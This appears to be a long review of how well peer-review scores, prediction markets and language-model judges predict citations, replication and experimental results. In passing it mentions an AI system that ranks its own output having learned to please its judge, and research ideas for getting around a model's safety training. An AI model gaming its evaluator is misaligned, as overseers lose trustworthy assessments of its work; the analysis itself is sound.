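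There is some evidence that staff chose well. About 1% of the grants that Li and Agha studied had percentiles worse than 50, and in that group, grants with worse scores received more citations. It is more likely that staff needed a very good reason to fund an application with a terrible score than that reviewers ranked the applications backwards.

Lindner and Nakamura conclude that nobody had yet run a proper test. It would require funding projects at random across the whole range of scores, keeping them unchanged after review, and using a better measure than citations, since striking results tend to be cited whether or not they are true. They are right about these requirements, but their stronger claim, that studies of funded grants are not valid tests at all, is harder to accept. Those studies can still show whether scores predict which funded projects do better.

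### Smaller studies and the case against cut-offs

Several studies of single NIH institutes found no link between review scores and grant results. One of them, which Fang and colleagues cite, covered just over 400 renewal grants. A sample that size would miss a correlation of 0.09 more often than not. Small sample size is a less likely explanation at the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), where Danthi and colleagues (2014) found no steady relation between percentile and citations in 1,492 grants. A sample that size should detect a correlation of 0.09 about nine times in ten. Lauer and colleagues (2015) then followed 6,873 of the institute's grants over thirty years. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, reports their AUC for predicting which grants would yield a paper in the most cited tenth as 0.52. NHLBI panels may have predicted slightly worse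 than NIH panels in general, but the relation is weak in both cases.

Extra money at NHLBI also created something close to an experiment. With funds from the American stimulus act, the institute supported 165 R01 grants that had missed its payline, the percentile cutoff for its normal funding, alongside 458 that had met it. Danthi and colleagues (2015) found no clear difference between the two groups in citation impact per million dollars.

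People at NIH have since emphasized this kind of result. NIH (2025) announced a unified funding strategy, in force since January 2026, under which institutes weigh reviews alongside their own priorities and no longer use paylines. At a webinar about the change (NIH, 2026), Nora Volkow, who directs its institute on drug abuse, said a similar comparison there had found no difference between stimulus grants just past the cut-off and ordinary ones. She said this fitted other studies showing that the score doesn't predict success.

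The comparison can't support that. Applications just above and below a cut-off have similar scores, so range restriction is most severe there. The NHLBI groups were also small. If their citations varied as much as those of R01 grants in general, the chance error in the difference between 165 and 458 grants would be about 18%, so the gap would have to reach roughly 35% to be convincing. But a group scoring ten percentile points worse should have only about 15% fewer citations. Since the stimulus grants were shorter and cheaper, equal impact per dollar could still mean less impact per grant.

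The result supports flexibility near the funding line, where a funder loses little by choosing between neighbouring applications for other reasons, or even at random. The bands that NIH proposed in August 2026 would allow much more flexibility than that. *NIH Proposes Changes to Peer Review Reporting Outcomes* (Cobb, 2026) lists them as the top 25% of scores, the next 25%, and everything else. Nearly all the applications NIH can afford to fund would be in the first band. At 1.6% per point, a grant at the 24th percentile would have about 30% fewer citations than one at the 1st, but staff would see both described as "Most Competitive". The Society for Neuroscience (2026) objects on much the same grounds, arguing that scores may fail to separate close neighbours yet still separate the top of a group from the bottom.

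### Other funders and unfunded proposals

*The Validation of Peer Review through Research Impact Measures* (Gallo, Carpenter and colleagues, 2014) followed 227 biomedical projects that an unnamed funder outside NIH chose from 2,063 applications. It compared the citations of the better-scored half with those of the rest, and the t-statistic of 2.66 implies a correlation of about 0.18 between scores and citations for individual projects. That is twice the NIH figure, but it still leaves about 97% of the variation unexplained. The paper also reports an R² of 0.44, which is much higher because it was calculated after averaging the citations of all projects with the same score. Averaging left 21 points and removed most of the scatter between projects.

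The Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large private funder in Denmark, kept individual reviewers' scores for both rejected and funded proposals. Franzoni, Guerini and Stanaj (2024), in *Expert predictions and errors in research funding decisions*, analysed 16,636 evaluations of 5,769 proposals. They had outcomes only for the funded proposals, so they used James Heckman's two-step correction. The first step estimates each proposal's chance of being funded, and the second uses that estimate to adjust the relation between scores and results. The correction needs a variable that affects funding but not the quality of the research. They used the reviewers' workload, on the theory that busy reviewers give noisier scores. The correction is wrong if weaker proposals tend to arrive in busy months.

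Even after this correction, scores overall predicted results weakly at best. Only scores from reviewers whose own papers were close to the proposal's subject predicted results. Expertise may therefore help with prediction, even though it did not increase agreement among reviewers in the grant study described earlier. These expert reviewers were usually right when they disliked a proposal but often far too optimistic when they liked one, so their scores are better suited to filtering out weak proposals than to picking the single best one.

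Funders normally choose which experts review which proposals, so the proposals with well-matched reviewers might just be easier to judge. *Causal Impact of Content-Aligned Expertise on Grant Peer-Review Predictive Performance* removes this problem by assigning proposals to reviewers at random. The registered experiment ran from December 2025 to January 2026.

Studies that follow rejected applicants, rather than their proposals, estimate how an award affects people's careers. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* (2026) compared successful and unsuccessful British applicants, weighting them to make the groups alike. It found no significant difference in publications or citations, though the successful applicants went on to raise more research money. The comparison doesn't show whether the proposals with better scores were better, because the rejected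 applicants may have worked on something else.

In *My Response to Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes from NIH Peer Review*, Marcum (2026) wants NIH to publish the scores of unfunded applications too. Outsiders could then look for rejected projects that went ahead with other money, although those would again be a selected group.

Conference papers avoid much of this difficulty, because the work already exists when reviewers reject it and can be published elsewhere. Wang compared ways of choosing extra papers to accept from 10,625 that ICLR rejected between 2017 and 2024. Choosing those with the highest average scores gave better citation results than a lottery. When the number of extra places was a tenth of the number of accepted papers, choosing those with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer did about as well as a lottery, and their later citations ranked 7.75 percentile points lower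 than those of the papers chosen by average score. Wang could trace citations for only about 70% of the rejected papers, and a finished paper is easier to judge than a plan. But the average score still helped somewhat to predict citations below the acceptance line, a range that studies of funded grants barely cover.

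## Testing scores against the later fate of papers

In 2021, Cortes and Lawrence traced what happened to the papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2014. They got citation counts for the 414 accepted papers from Semantic Scholar, a free index of scientific literature. They also searched it for the 1,264 rejected papers, looking for a similar title and the same contact author, and found 680. Of those, 427 had appeared at another conference or in a journal, 177 were only on the preprint server arXiv, and 76 were PDFs with no venue.

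Some of the papers had thousands of citations, so they put the counts on a logarithmic scale before calculating any correlations:

citation impact = log₁₀(1 + citations)

A paper with 9 citations scores 1, one with 99 scores 2, and one with 999 scores 3. Adding 1 to each citation count before taking the logarithm keeps uncited papers in the analysis, because zero has no logarithm. The scale reduces the weight of very high citation counts, since going from 9 citations to 99 adds as much as going from 999 to 9,999. A judge could therefore do well on this scale by distinguishing rarely cited papers from moderately cited ones, even if it couldn't recognise a highly cited one.

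| What reviewers scored | Papers | Correlation with citation impact |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | Accepted | 0.05 |
| Quality | Rejected | 0.22 |
| Potential for major impact | Accepted | 0.16 |
| Confidence in their own review | Accepted | 0.25 |

The standard errors are about 0.05 for accepted papers and 0.04 for rejected ones, so only the figure for accepted papers is indistinguishable from zero. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that NeurIPS reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

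Range restriction explains part of that contrast. If quality scores follow a bell curve and NeurIPS accepts the top quarter, the accepted papers' scores are only about two-thirds as spread out as the rejected papers' scores. A relation that produces a correlation of 0.22 among rejected papers would therefore produce one of about 0.15 among accepted papers. The observed correlation among accepted papers was 0.05, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to just under 0.15. So the reviewers probably did worse among accepted papers, but by less than the raw correlations suggest.

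Pooling all the papers makes the relation look much stronger, but Cortes and Lawrence warn against using that result. Accepted papers came out earlier, and presentation at NeurIPS probably brought them extra citations, so the decision itself caused some of the relation. Journals have the same problem. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* points out that reviewers' comments may improve a rejected manuscript, and that authors tend to cite prominent journals more. The advantage of prominent venues could inflate even the 0.22 a little, because rejected papers with better scores may have been published in better-known venues.

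The rejected group also contained some very successful papers. The most cited had more citations than all but two of the papers NeurIPS accepted.

Asking reviewers directly about impact helped somewhat, but their yes-or-no answers were noisy. When two committees reviewed the same papers, their average impact scores correlated at just 0.27. If that figure also holds among accepted papers, removing all the noise would raise the correlation with citations from 0.16 to 0.16 / √0.27, or about 0.3. A conference could achieve part of that increase by asking more reviewers.

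It's odd that confidence did best, because a reviewer's confidence isn't an opinion about the paper's merit. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clear writing makes reviewers more confident and also brings citations. Reviewers may also feel surer in busy fields, where more people can cite the paper.

### Why newer papers show a stronger relation

Larger studies find a weak but real relation between review scores and citations among accepted papers. In *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research*, Hoepner, Eshuijs and colleagues (2025) compared average review scores with the logarithm of citations per month. For NeurIPS, the correlation was 0.085 in both 2021 and 2022 and 0.103 in 2023. They call this negligible, and it is for judging a single paper. But each year had more than 2,000 papers, so even 0.085 is about four standard errors from zero. For 4,920 ICLR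 papers from 2018 to 2023, the correlation was 0.148.

Two other studies of ICLR found similar results. *What Have We Learned from OpenReview?* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2021) matched 5,527 submissions to citation data and found a relation that Hoepner and colleagues describe as weak and positive. *An Open Review of OpenReview* (Tran, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2020) studied submissions from 2017 to 2020. According to Huang and Zhou, it found correlations for the 2020 conference of 0.17 among papers accepted as posters and 0.22 among rejected or withdrawn ones. Range restriction alone could explain a gap that small, so the sharp contrast at NeurIPS in 2014 may not be typical.

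Huang and Zhou then reported a far higher figure, a rank correlation of 0.568. They compared reviewers' average scores for 232 submissions to ICLR 2025 with the citations each paper had received by August 2026.

| Study | Conference | Accepted papers | Rejected papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cortes and Lawrence | NeurIPS 2014 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| Tran and colleagues | ICLR 2020 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Hoepner and colleagues | ICLR 2018–2023 | 0.15 | – |
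| Hoepner and colleagues | NeurIPS 2021–2023 | 0.09–0.10 | – |
| Huang and Zhou | ICLR 2025 | 0.43 | 0.41 |

The 0.568 figure covers both accepted and rejected papers, so it includes any boost from acceptance itself. The fair comparison is between 0.43 and the other figures for accepted papers, where the gap is still large.

Most of it probably comes from how Huang and Zhou chose their papers. To test model reviewers across the whole scale, they took 30 papers from each score between 2 and 8, plus every paper they could find at 1, 9 and 10. Real submissions cluster in the middle, and 61% of that year's had an average score between 5 and 7. The standard deviation of scores was 2.16 in the sample and 1.16 in the full pool. This is the reverse of range restriction, and the wider spread makes any judge look better. Applying the correction formula for range restriction backwards lowers 0.568 to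 about 0.35. The same correction lowers 0.43 to about 0.25, if the sample stretched the accepted papers' scores by the same factor.

The sample was also small, with only 126 papers in the citation analysis, of which 74 were accepted, 34 rejected and the rest withdrawn. For the 74 accepted papers, the 95% confidence interval around 0.43 runs from roughly 0.22 to 0.60. The lower end is about 0.12 after adjusting for the spread of scores, so the ICLR 2025 result is compatible with the 0.15 that Hoepner and colleagues found in a sample more than sixty times as large. For the 34 rejected papers, the interval runs from about 0.08 to 0.66, which is so wide that the figure of 0.41 adds little.

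The effect of the missing papers is harder to judge. Huang and Zhou found 163 of the 232 papers on Semantic Scholar, but could only date the citations of the 135 that had a DOI, a permanent identifier that publishers assign. This excluded 26 papers that had citations and complete scores from the model reviewers. They also dropped papers with no citations or incomplete scores. The analysis therefore favours papers that were cited and formally published. Adding the uncited papers might strengthen the correlation if they also had the worst scores. Hoepner and colleagues left out uncited papers too, so that choice doesn't explain why the two studies' results differ.

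The citation window might also explain the different results, because Huang and Zhou counted citations over 17 months and Cortes and Lawrence over seven years. Early citations could depend more on visibility, and ICLR publishes its review scores, so a high score might itself attract readers. Huang and Zhou got almost the same correlation, 0.564, with a 12-month window, but that is only five months shorter. Hoepner and colleagues provide better evidence with yearly ICLR figures. The correlation was 0.184 for papers from 2018, which had had years to collect citations, and 0.168 for papers from 2023. If scores mainly predicted early attention, the correlation should be weaker for the older papers, but it was slightly stronger.

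The source of the citation counts mattered much more than the window. In an earlier version of their analysis, Huang and Zhou used a different database and got a correlation of only 0.189. Of the 123 papers in both collections, the earlier database listed 57% as uncited, while Semantic Scholar listed 8% as uncited at the same cutoff date, with a median of 11 citations. The earlier database had not indexed recent work properly. A weak correlation can therefore result from bad outcome data, even when the judge is reasonably good.

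For accepted papers at a normal conference, the correlation between review scores and citations is probably between 0.1 and 0.2. At 0.15, if scores and citations both follow a bell curve, the higher-scored of two accepted papers is also the more cited about 55% of the time. Among all submissions, the adjusted figure of 0.35 would give about 61%, although acceptance itself accounts for some of that.

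The ICLR 2025 sample also gives a rare direct test of whether review scores identify the most cited papers. Of the 126 papers, 13 were in the top tenth for citations. The ten papers with the best review scores included 5 of those 13, where random choice would average one. The scores did much better than the accepted papers from NeurIPS 2014 would suggest. But Huang and Zhou call these counts very noisy, and their sample had far more papers with exceptional scores than a normal year's accepted papers would.

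Authors may know things about their papers that reviewers don't. *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (2025) draws on an experiment at another large machine learning conference, ICML, and describes authors' rankings of their own papers as a powerful predictor of impact beyond peer review. This may not hold for an AI system that ranks its own output, because the system may lack an author's knowledge of how the work went or may have learned to please the judge.

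### Journals and the papers they turned away

Journal referees seem to predict citations too. Card and DellaVigna (2020) found that referees' ratings of submissions to four economics journals predicted how many citations the papers later received. The best-known evidence on the other side comes from medicine. Siler, Lee and Bero (2015) followed manuscripts that three leading journals, the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, *The BMJ* and *The Lancet*, received in 2003 and 2004. They compared the accepted papers with those that the journals rejected but that eventually appeared elsewhere, according to their description quoted in Bloom's *Peer review and gatekeeping* (2014).

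Siler and colleagues rated how enthusiastic each referee's report was and found that papers with more enthusiastic reports generally went on to receive more citations. But the journals had rejected the 14 most cited of the 808 manuscripts that were eventually published. Editors had turned down 12 of those 14 without sending them to referees.

This result doesn't show that the journals did worse than chance, though people often cite it as proof that journals reject breakthroughs. The three journals published only 62 of the 808 manuscripts. If they had picked 62 at random, they would have included about one of the top 14 on average, and none of them about a third of the time. Most submissions were also rejected without review by at least one journal (772 of the original 1,008, or 77%), so a random 14 would include about 11 of these.

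This is still a poor result for the journals, since a good judge should have done much better than chance among the most-cited papers. Publication in *The Lancet* should also have brought the accepted papers more citations. But most of the failure occurred in the editors' initial screening, which rejected 12 of the 14 papers before referees saw them. Not every rejection was necessarily a mistake, either. Fiona Godlee, then editor of *The BMJ*, said that an excellent biotechnology study might fall outside a clinical journal's interests.

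Editors at other prominent journals filter just as hard. CORDIS's *The truth about getting published in science* reports that editors reject roughly 80% of submissions to *Science* before review and more than 70% of those to *Science Advances*. An AI research system with a low-compute first filter works the same way, so its more careful judge will never evaluate most of the candidates.

A smaller journal, the *Journal of Artificial Societies and Social Simulation*, did better. *Assessing peer review by gauging the fate of rejected manuscripts* found that manuscripts it rejected and other journals later published averaged 13.7 citations, against 34.4 for the articles it published. Publication in better-known journals doesn't seem to have closed the gap. Although 57% of the manuscripts that moved went to journals with a higher impact factor, a measure of a journal's average citations, only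 38% received more citations than the original journal's own articles from the same year. These averages don't show whether the journal rejected its most important submission, though.

### Whether reviewers mark down novel work

If reviewers dislike unfamiliar ideas, their scores will be least useful for the rare work that changes a field. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, tested whether they do, using a real grant competition at an American medical school. They recruited 142 researchers to evaluate 150 short proposals about endocrine disease, and randomly assigned 15 proposals to each evaluator. Without knowing who had written the proposals, the evaluators rated each one's likely impact on patients, disease care or research from 1 to 10, which produced 2,130 scores.

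Boudreau and colleagues measured a proposal's novelty as the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in a published paper. A librarian chose each proposal's keywords from the standard medical vocabulary, which has more than 26,000 terms. The researchers then checked every pair against PubMed, the main index of the biomedical literature. A proposal with 12 keywords, for example, has 66 pairs.

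The expected score was 2.67 points lower for the most novel proposal than for the least novel, a difference of about one standard deviation of all scores. This estimate uses the 689 scores with enough information about the applicants to adjust for their publications and citations, as well as for features such as a proposal's length and subject. Scores rose slightly as proposals went from very conventional to moderately novel, and the drop came mostly from the most novel fifth.

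An earlier version, *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2012), had described the penalty as uniform and put it at 4.5 percentile points in rank for each standard deviation of novelty. That is about 7 places among 150 proposals, which could change whether a proposal near the cutoff is funded. It also found that doubts about feasibility could explain less than half of the penalty.

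The experiment can't show that the evaluators were wrong, because nobody followed the proposals to see how they turned out. A low score for a novel idea might have been a good forecast, since some pairs of keywords have never appeared together because the combination isn't promising. Boudreau and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out that novel work really is less valuable on average. Even if it is, a funder might still want some of these proposals for the small chance of a very large success, which an average impact score doesn't show.

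Evaluators closest to a proposal's subject also scored it 0.86 points lower than those furthest away. Evaluators were assigned at random, so this effect is causal, and a proposal's score depends partly on who reads it. Boudreau and colleagues think that specialists notice more faults. Being harsher doesn't make specialists worse judges, since their scores were the only ones that predicted results at the Novo Nordisk Foundation.

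Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, looked for a link between review scores and disruption, using what happened after ICLR papers came out. The study covers 36,113 submissions from 2017 to 2025. An algorithm takes many random walks through the network of citations between them and gives each paper two vectors, which are lists of numbers that work like coordinates. The past vector p represents the work that led up to the paper and the future vector f represents the work that followed it. The disruption score is

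Δ = 1 − (f · p) / (|f| |p|)

The fraction is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, so Δ is close to 0 for a paper whose successors resemble its predecessors. Δ grows as the later work differs more from the earlier work.

Among 8,586 accepted papers, the rank correlation between average review score and disruption was −0.003. Because the sample is so large, the 95% confidence interval is narrow, from about −0.02 to 0.02. Rejected papers were slightly more likely than accepted ones to be in the most disruptive tenth (10.3% versus 9.5%).

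The same scores did correlate with ordinary citations among rejected papers. Those within half a point of the year's typical accepted score had a median of 9 citations, while those with lower scores had a median of 5. ICLR reviewers therefore seem somewhat able to predict how much a paper will be used, but not how disruptive it will be, at least as this algorithm measures disruption.

A very noisy disruption score would give a correlation near zero even if reviewers had some ability to recognize disruptive work. The score does contain some signal. It correlates at 0.30 with citations per year, and it identifies the most cited 2% of papers with an AUC of 0.83, using citations from other ICLR submissions. But it places a Best Paper winner on diffusion models, the technique behind many image generators, at only the 26th percentile for disruption. It also excludes citations from outside ICLR,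 and Huang warns that individual papers' ranks depend on how the random walks are set up.

Huang also argues that the errors follow a pattern. Reviewers ranked papers on fashionable subjects such as text-to-video generation higher than disruption scores would, and ranked papers on quantum machine learning lower. Papers that preceded a surge of citations between separate topics ranked 15 percentile points higher by disruption than by review score. The study's largest gap, 59 points, is for a category called "recognition-misaligned", but it isn't evidence of anything because it follows largely from the category's definition, which is high disruption together with low or conflicting review scores.

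### Problems with using citations as the outcome

The value of every result in this section depends on whether citations are worth predicting. One difficulty is that citations can come late. Ke and colleagues (2015) studied "sleeping beauties", papers that receive almost no attention for years and then suddenly become important. Such a paper can look like a failure even when its citations are counted over seven years. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017) found that highly novel papers are generally slow to gather citations, so their early counts understate their impact. If reviewers also undervalue these papers, their low scores will look accurate over 17 months but may turn out to be wrong over twenty years.

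Citations also depend on how many people work on a subject. Hoepner and colleagues suggest that this could hide part of the relation between scores and citations at broad conferences, because a good paper in a small field has few people to cite it. When they separated ICLR 2023 papers by field, the correlation grew stronger in some fields and disappeared in others. Comparing each paper only with others from its own field and year would remove much of the problem, but the samples would be smaller.

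Citations also don't agree well with other ways of judging merit. Eyre-Walker and Stoletzki (2013) compared them with experts' assessments after publication and with the journal's impact factor, and concluded that all three were poor measures of merit. A weak link between citations and merit can make a reviewer look worse at judging papers than they are. Suppose a reviewer's scores correlate with papers' true merit at 0.4, and citations correlate with it at 0.5. If the errors in the two are unrelated, scores and citations will correlate at only 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2.

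But the errors in review scores and citation counts may well be related, in which case the correlation overstates how well reviewers judge merit. Tran and colleagues found strong institutional bias in ICLR's decisions, even after controlling for the quality of the papers. If the researchers who later cite those papers favour the same institutions, reviewers will appear to predict impact when they are really predicting the field's shared bias. A shared preference for fashionable topics would have the same effect. Citation counts alone therefore can't show whether a reviewer whose scores have a correlation of 0.2 with citations is a fairly good judge of merit or only knows what is popular.

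## Testing forecasts of replication and experimental results

A field's tastes affect who gets cited more than they affect whether an independent team can repeat a result. Replication is therefore a better test than citation counts of whether a judge can recognise true findings. Researchers have repeated several hundred published studies, mostly in the social sciences, and nearly all had passed peer review.

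The main projects counted a replication as successful if it found a statistically significant effect (p < 0.05) in the same direction as the original. A p-value below 0.05 means that a result at least as strong would occur less than 5% of the time if there were no real effect.

| Project | Tested | Replicated |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology, 2015 | 100 studies | 36% |
| Experimental economics, 2016 | 18 studies | 61% |
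| Social science in *Nature* and *Science*, 2018 | 21 studies | 62% |
| SCORE, 2026 | 164 papers | 49% |

The replication rate in psychology is 39% when the teams that repeated the studies judge success themselves. The New York Times (2026) reports that fewer than half of 50 repeated cancer biology experiments replicated.

*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner et al., 2026) reports replications of positive results from 54 well-known journals. They were part of SCORE, a programme funded by DARPA, the American military's research agency. The samples were large enough that the median replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect of the original size. About half of the replications succeeded, whereas the great majority should have if the original effect sizes had been right. The median effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 in the original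 studies to 0.10 in the replications.

The replication success rate depends heavily on the criterion. Tyner and colleagues applied thirteen criteria and got rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. The highest rate came from pooling the original and new data, which counts the original result as part of the evidence that it replicated. A failed replication also doesn't prove that the original finding was false, since the new study may differ from the original in a way that affects the result.

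A finding published in a good journal seems to have roughly even odds of replicating. The replication projects included no rejected papers, so we can't use them to measure how well referees separate sound papers from unsound ones. We can use them to test whether anyone can predict which published findings will replicate.

### Betting on replications

In *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research* (2015), Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues had psychologists bet on the replications of 44 studies in the psychology project. They ran two rounds of markets, with 47 active traders in the first and 45 in the second. Each trader got $100, and nobody could bet on a replication they were helping to carry out.

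Traders bought and sold contracts that paid $1 if a study replicated and nothing if it didn't. Someone who thinks a study has a 70% chance of replicating has reason to buy a contract at 55 cents, because they expect it to pay 70 cents on average. Buying pushes the price up and selling pushes it down, so the final price can be read as the traders' estimate of the probability that the study will replicate.

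A small market may not have a buyer for every seller, so a computer program took the other side of each trade. It set the price with the formula

P = exp(s/b) / (exp(s/b) + 1)

where s is the number of contracts it has sold, minus those it has bought back, and b controls how far each trade moves the price. Dreber and colleagues set b to 100. At the start s is 0 and the price is 50 cents. A trader who then spends $10 gets about 19 contracts and moves the price to 55 cents. If the study replicates, the trader makes about $9, and if it fails, the trader loses the $10. Spending the whole $100 on one study would move its price to 82 cents, so a strong opinion costs a lot to express.

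The replicating teams finished 41 of the studies, and 16 (39%) replicated. If a price above 50 cents counts as a prediction of success, the markets were right on 29 of the 41 (71%). That is clearly better than a coin toss, but always predicting failure would have been right on 25. Nobody knew the failure rate beforehand, however, and the traders overestimated the replication rate, with an average final price of 55 cents.

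Dreber and colleagues also worked backwards from the prices to the chance that each hypothesis was true. A replication can succeed because the hypothesis is true and the study detects it, or because of a false positive, so

price = p × power + (1 − p) × false-positive rate

where p is the chance that the hypothesis is true and power is the chance of detecting a true effect. With a price of 0.55, power of 95% and a false-positive rate of 2.5% (only false positives in the original direction count), p is 0.525/0.925, or about 57%. A similar step removes the evidence of the original study. By their estimate, the median hypothesis had only a 9% chance of being true before anyone tested it. The journals had mostly published long shots that came off once.

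The markets did better on the experiments from *Nature* and *Science*. Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science*, planned to collect enough data for a 90% chance of detecting an effect half the original size. According to the Center for Open Science's *Do social science research findings published in Nature and Science replicate?* (2018), the markets correctly predicted the results of 18 of the 21 studies. Always predicting success would have been correct for 13.

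Pooling four such projects gives a more reliable estimate. *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes* reports that the markets were 73% accurate (76 of 104 predictions) and simple surveys 66% (68 of 103). Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting replicability*, found that market prices correlated with the outcomes at 0.58 and average survey answers at 0.56. Averaging researchers' survey answers therefore provides most of the information, and betting adds only a little. Both methods tend to be too optimistic, and *Replication Markets in the Social and Behavioural Sciences* reports average beliefs about 10 percentage points above the actual replication rates.

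These correlations are far higher than the 0.1 to 0.2 between review scores and citations among accepted conference papers. The comparison is loose because the outcomes and fields differ. But the forecasters were also judging a selected group, since every finding in the markets had passed review.

Forecasters rely partly on information that is available to almost anyone. In *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, 233 people without a psychology PhD predicted with 59% accuracy whether each of 27 findings would replicate. Accuracy rose to 67% when they also learned how strong the original evidence was.

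### Human and machine forecasts in SCORE

SCORE collected human forecasts for about 3,000 papers, far more than anyone could replicate. One team, Replication Markets, used surveys and betting. The other, repliCATS, had small groups discuss each claim and then combined their estimates mathematically. Mody and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science*, checked both against 37 replications:

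| | Replication Markets | repliCATS |
|---|---|---|
| Median accuracy | 73% | 68% |
| Median AUC | 0.76 | 0.76 |

An AUC of 0.76 is well above the 0.54 for NIH percentiles in predicting citations. But with only 37 replications, the 95% confidence interval around an accuracy of 73% is about 57% to 85%, so the two methods can't be ranked. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) gives 76% and 78% for the human forecasts, but those figures use the best-performing metric for each method.

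The machines did much worse. *Innovations In Machine Assessment Of Replicability* (Rajtmajer et al., 2026) reports on three systems, one of which ran a market populated by bots. All three failed to distinguish findings that replicated from findings that didn't.

The reason may be that the developers built the systems to predict human experts' assessments, since few replication results existed. The outputs matched the spread of those assessments modestly well, but a model can learn that experts give most claims a probability near 60% and still rank the claims almost at random. A reward model trained on old reviews carries the same risk.

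*Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences* (Abatayo et al., 2026) compared the human and machine forecasts. Their correlations with replication ranged from −0.10 to 0.47, with a median of 0.23. If forecasts follow a bell curve, the human forecasts' AUC of 0.76 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.45, near the top of that range. Other possible signs of credibility predicted replication much less well, with a median correlation of 0.08, ignoring sign.

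### Why a direct question may do better

Dreber and colleagues asked each participant "How likely do you think it is that this hypothesis will be replicated". By contrast, a referee scoring a paper's quality has to weigh soundness against interest, clarity and novelty, which can favor different scores.

Suppose a referee's opinion of a paper's soundness correlates with replication at 0.6, and the referee's opinion of how interesting it is correlates with replication at −0.3, because surprising claims are less often true. Suppose also that the two opinions correlate with each other at −0.3. If the overall score is their sum, its correlation with replication is

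(0.6 − 0.3) / √(1 + 1 − 0.6) = 0.3 / 1.18 ≈ 0.25

The numbers are invented, but they show how a referee could have a good idea of which findings will hold up and still give scores that barely reflect it.

A forecaster also knows exactly what will count as success, and someone will later check the forecast against the result, which nobody can do with a quality score of 7.

Asking people directly whether a result will replicate doesn't guarantee accurate forecasts. In the 2015 study, the average survey answer was right for only 58% of the replications, and weighting the answers by people's self-rated expertise lowered this to 50%. These projects also had no referees' scores for the same papers, so I am only inferring that direct forecasts are more accurate than ordinary review scores. I expect they are, but a developer can easily test this by asking the same judge for both.

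### Citations and replication

Interesting findings may also attract citations whether or not they are true. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, compared citations for 80 papers from the psychology, economics and *Nature*/*Science* replication projects. Within each project, papers that replicated had on average 153 fewer citations by the end of 2019 than papers that did not, a difference of about 16 a year. Papers with low prediction-market odds of replicating also had more citations.

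The gap stayed about the same after the replication failures became public. Only 12% of later citations to the papers that failed to replicate acknowledged the failure.

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that editors and referees apply lower standards to a paper when its results are more interesting. That fits the data, but they say their results aren't evidence about causes. The sample is also small, given how unevenly citations are distributed. They also report that when all the projects are pooled without adjustment, papers with weaker replications have slightly fewer citations, not more. One likely explanation is that papers in *Nature* and *Science* are cited far more than papers in psychology journals, and their results also replicated more often.

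Other studies don't find the same pattern. *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* concludes that citations don't predict replicability. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, describe two analyses of the psychology project in which failure to replicate was associated with fewer citations, though neither effect was close to statistically significant. They also followed 228 papers that failed to replicate and estimated that citations fell by 14% afterwards, from about 24 a year to 21. This suggests that researchers react to failed replications, if slowly, but it doesn't test whether those papers were cited more to begin with.

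None of these studies found a clear tendency for true findings to get more citations, and whether false findings get more is unsettled. A judge trained on citation counts, like the reward model that Tong and colleagues built, might therefore not favour findings that replicate, and if Serra-Garcia and Gneezy are right, it would favour those that don't. This evidence comes from social science experiments. In machine learning, citations may depend more on whether a method works, because researchers often have to run it before they build on it.

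### Models that forecast results

A language model can also predict how an experiment will turn out. The main difficulty in testing this is that the result may be in the model's training data.

BrainBench, a test from *Large Language Models Surpass Human Experts in Predicting Neuroscience Results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024), uses abstracts published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023. Experts wrote a second version of each abstract with different results but the same background and methods, and the task is to pick the original. Luo and colleagues counted the version that was more probable under a model as that model's choice. The models averaged 81% accuracy and 171 human experts averaged 63%, where guessing would give 50%.

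Luo and colleagues checked for memorisation by comparing how predictable each abstract was to a model with how well an ordinary compression program compressed it. A memorised text should be unusually predictable for its complexity, and they found no sign of this. Accuracy also fell sharply when the models were given only the altered sentences, so the models were using the background and methods.

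But BrainBench treats the published result as the correct answer, so a model gets the point for choosing it even if the finding is false. A high score therefore shows that a model can predict what neuroscientists report, which is useful but different from predicting what will replicate.

Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, tested predictions of effect sizes. In the 2024 preprint, they had GPT-4 simulate the answers of Americans in 70 survey experiments with 476 measured effects. The predicted effects correlated with the actual effects at 0.85, and the predictions were at least as accurate as those of human forecasters. The correlation was 0.90 for studies that were still unpublished and so could not have been in the training data. However, survey experiments are probably a favourable case for language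 models, because the participants read text and answer questions about it.

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing what an AI research system needs. A language model judge reads descriptions of two research ideas, such as two ways of getting around a model's safety training, and predicts which will score better on a set of benchmarks. Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on about 6,000 such pairs and let it search earlier papers. They tested it on 1,585 pairs published after the base model's training data ended.

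The system was right 77% of the time on the full test set. On the language-processing pairs that 25 human experts also judged, it scored 64% and the experts 49%, about the same as guessing. OpenAI's o3, without the special training, also did no better than chance. This suggests that the training on past results mattered, but it is weak evidence about current models, which are much better than o3.

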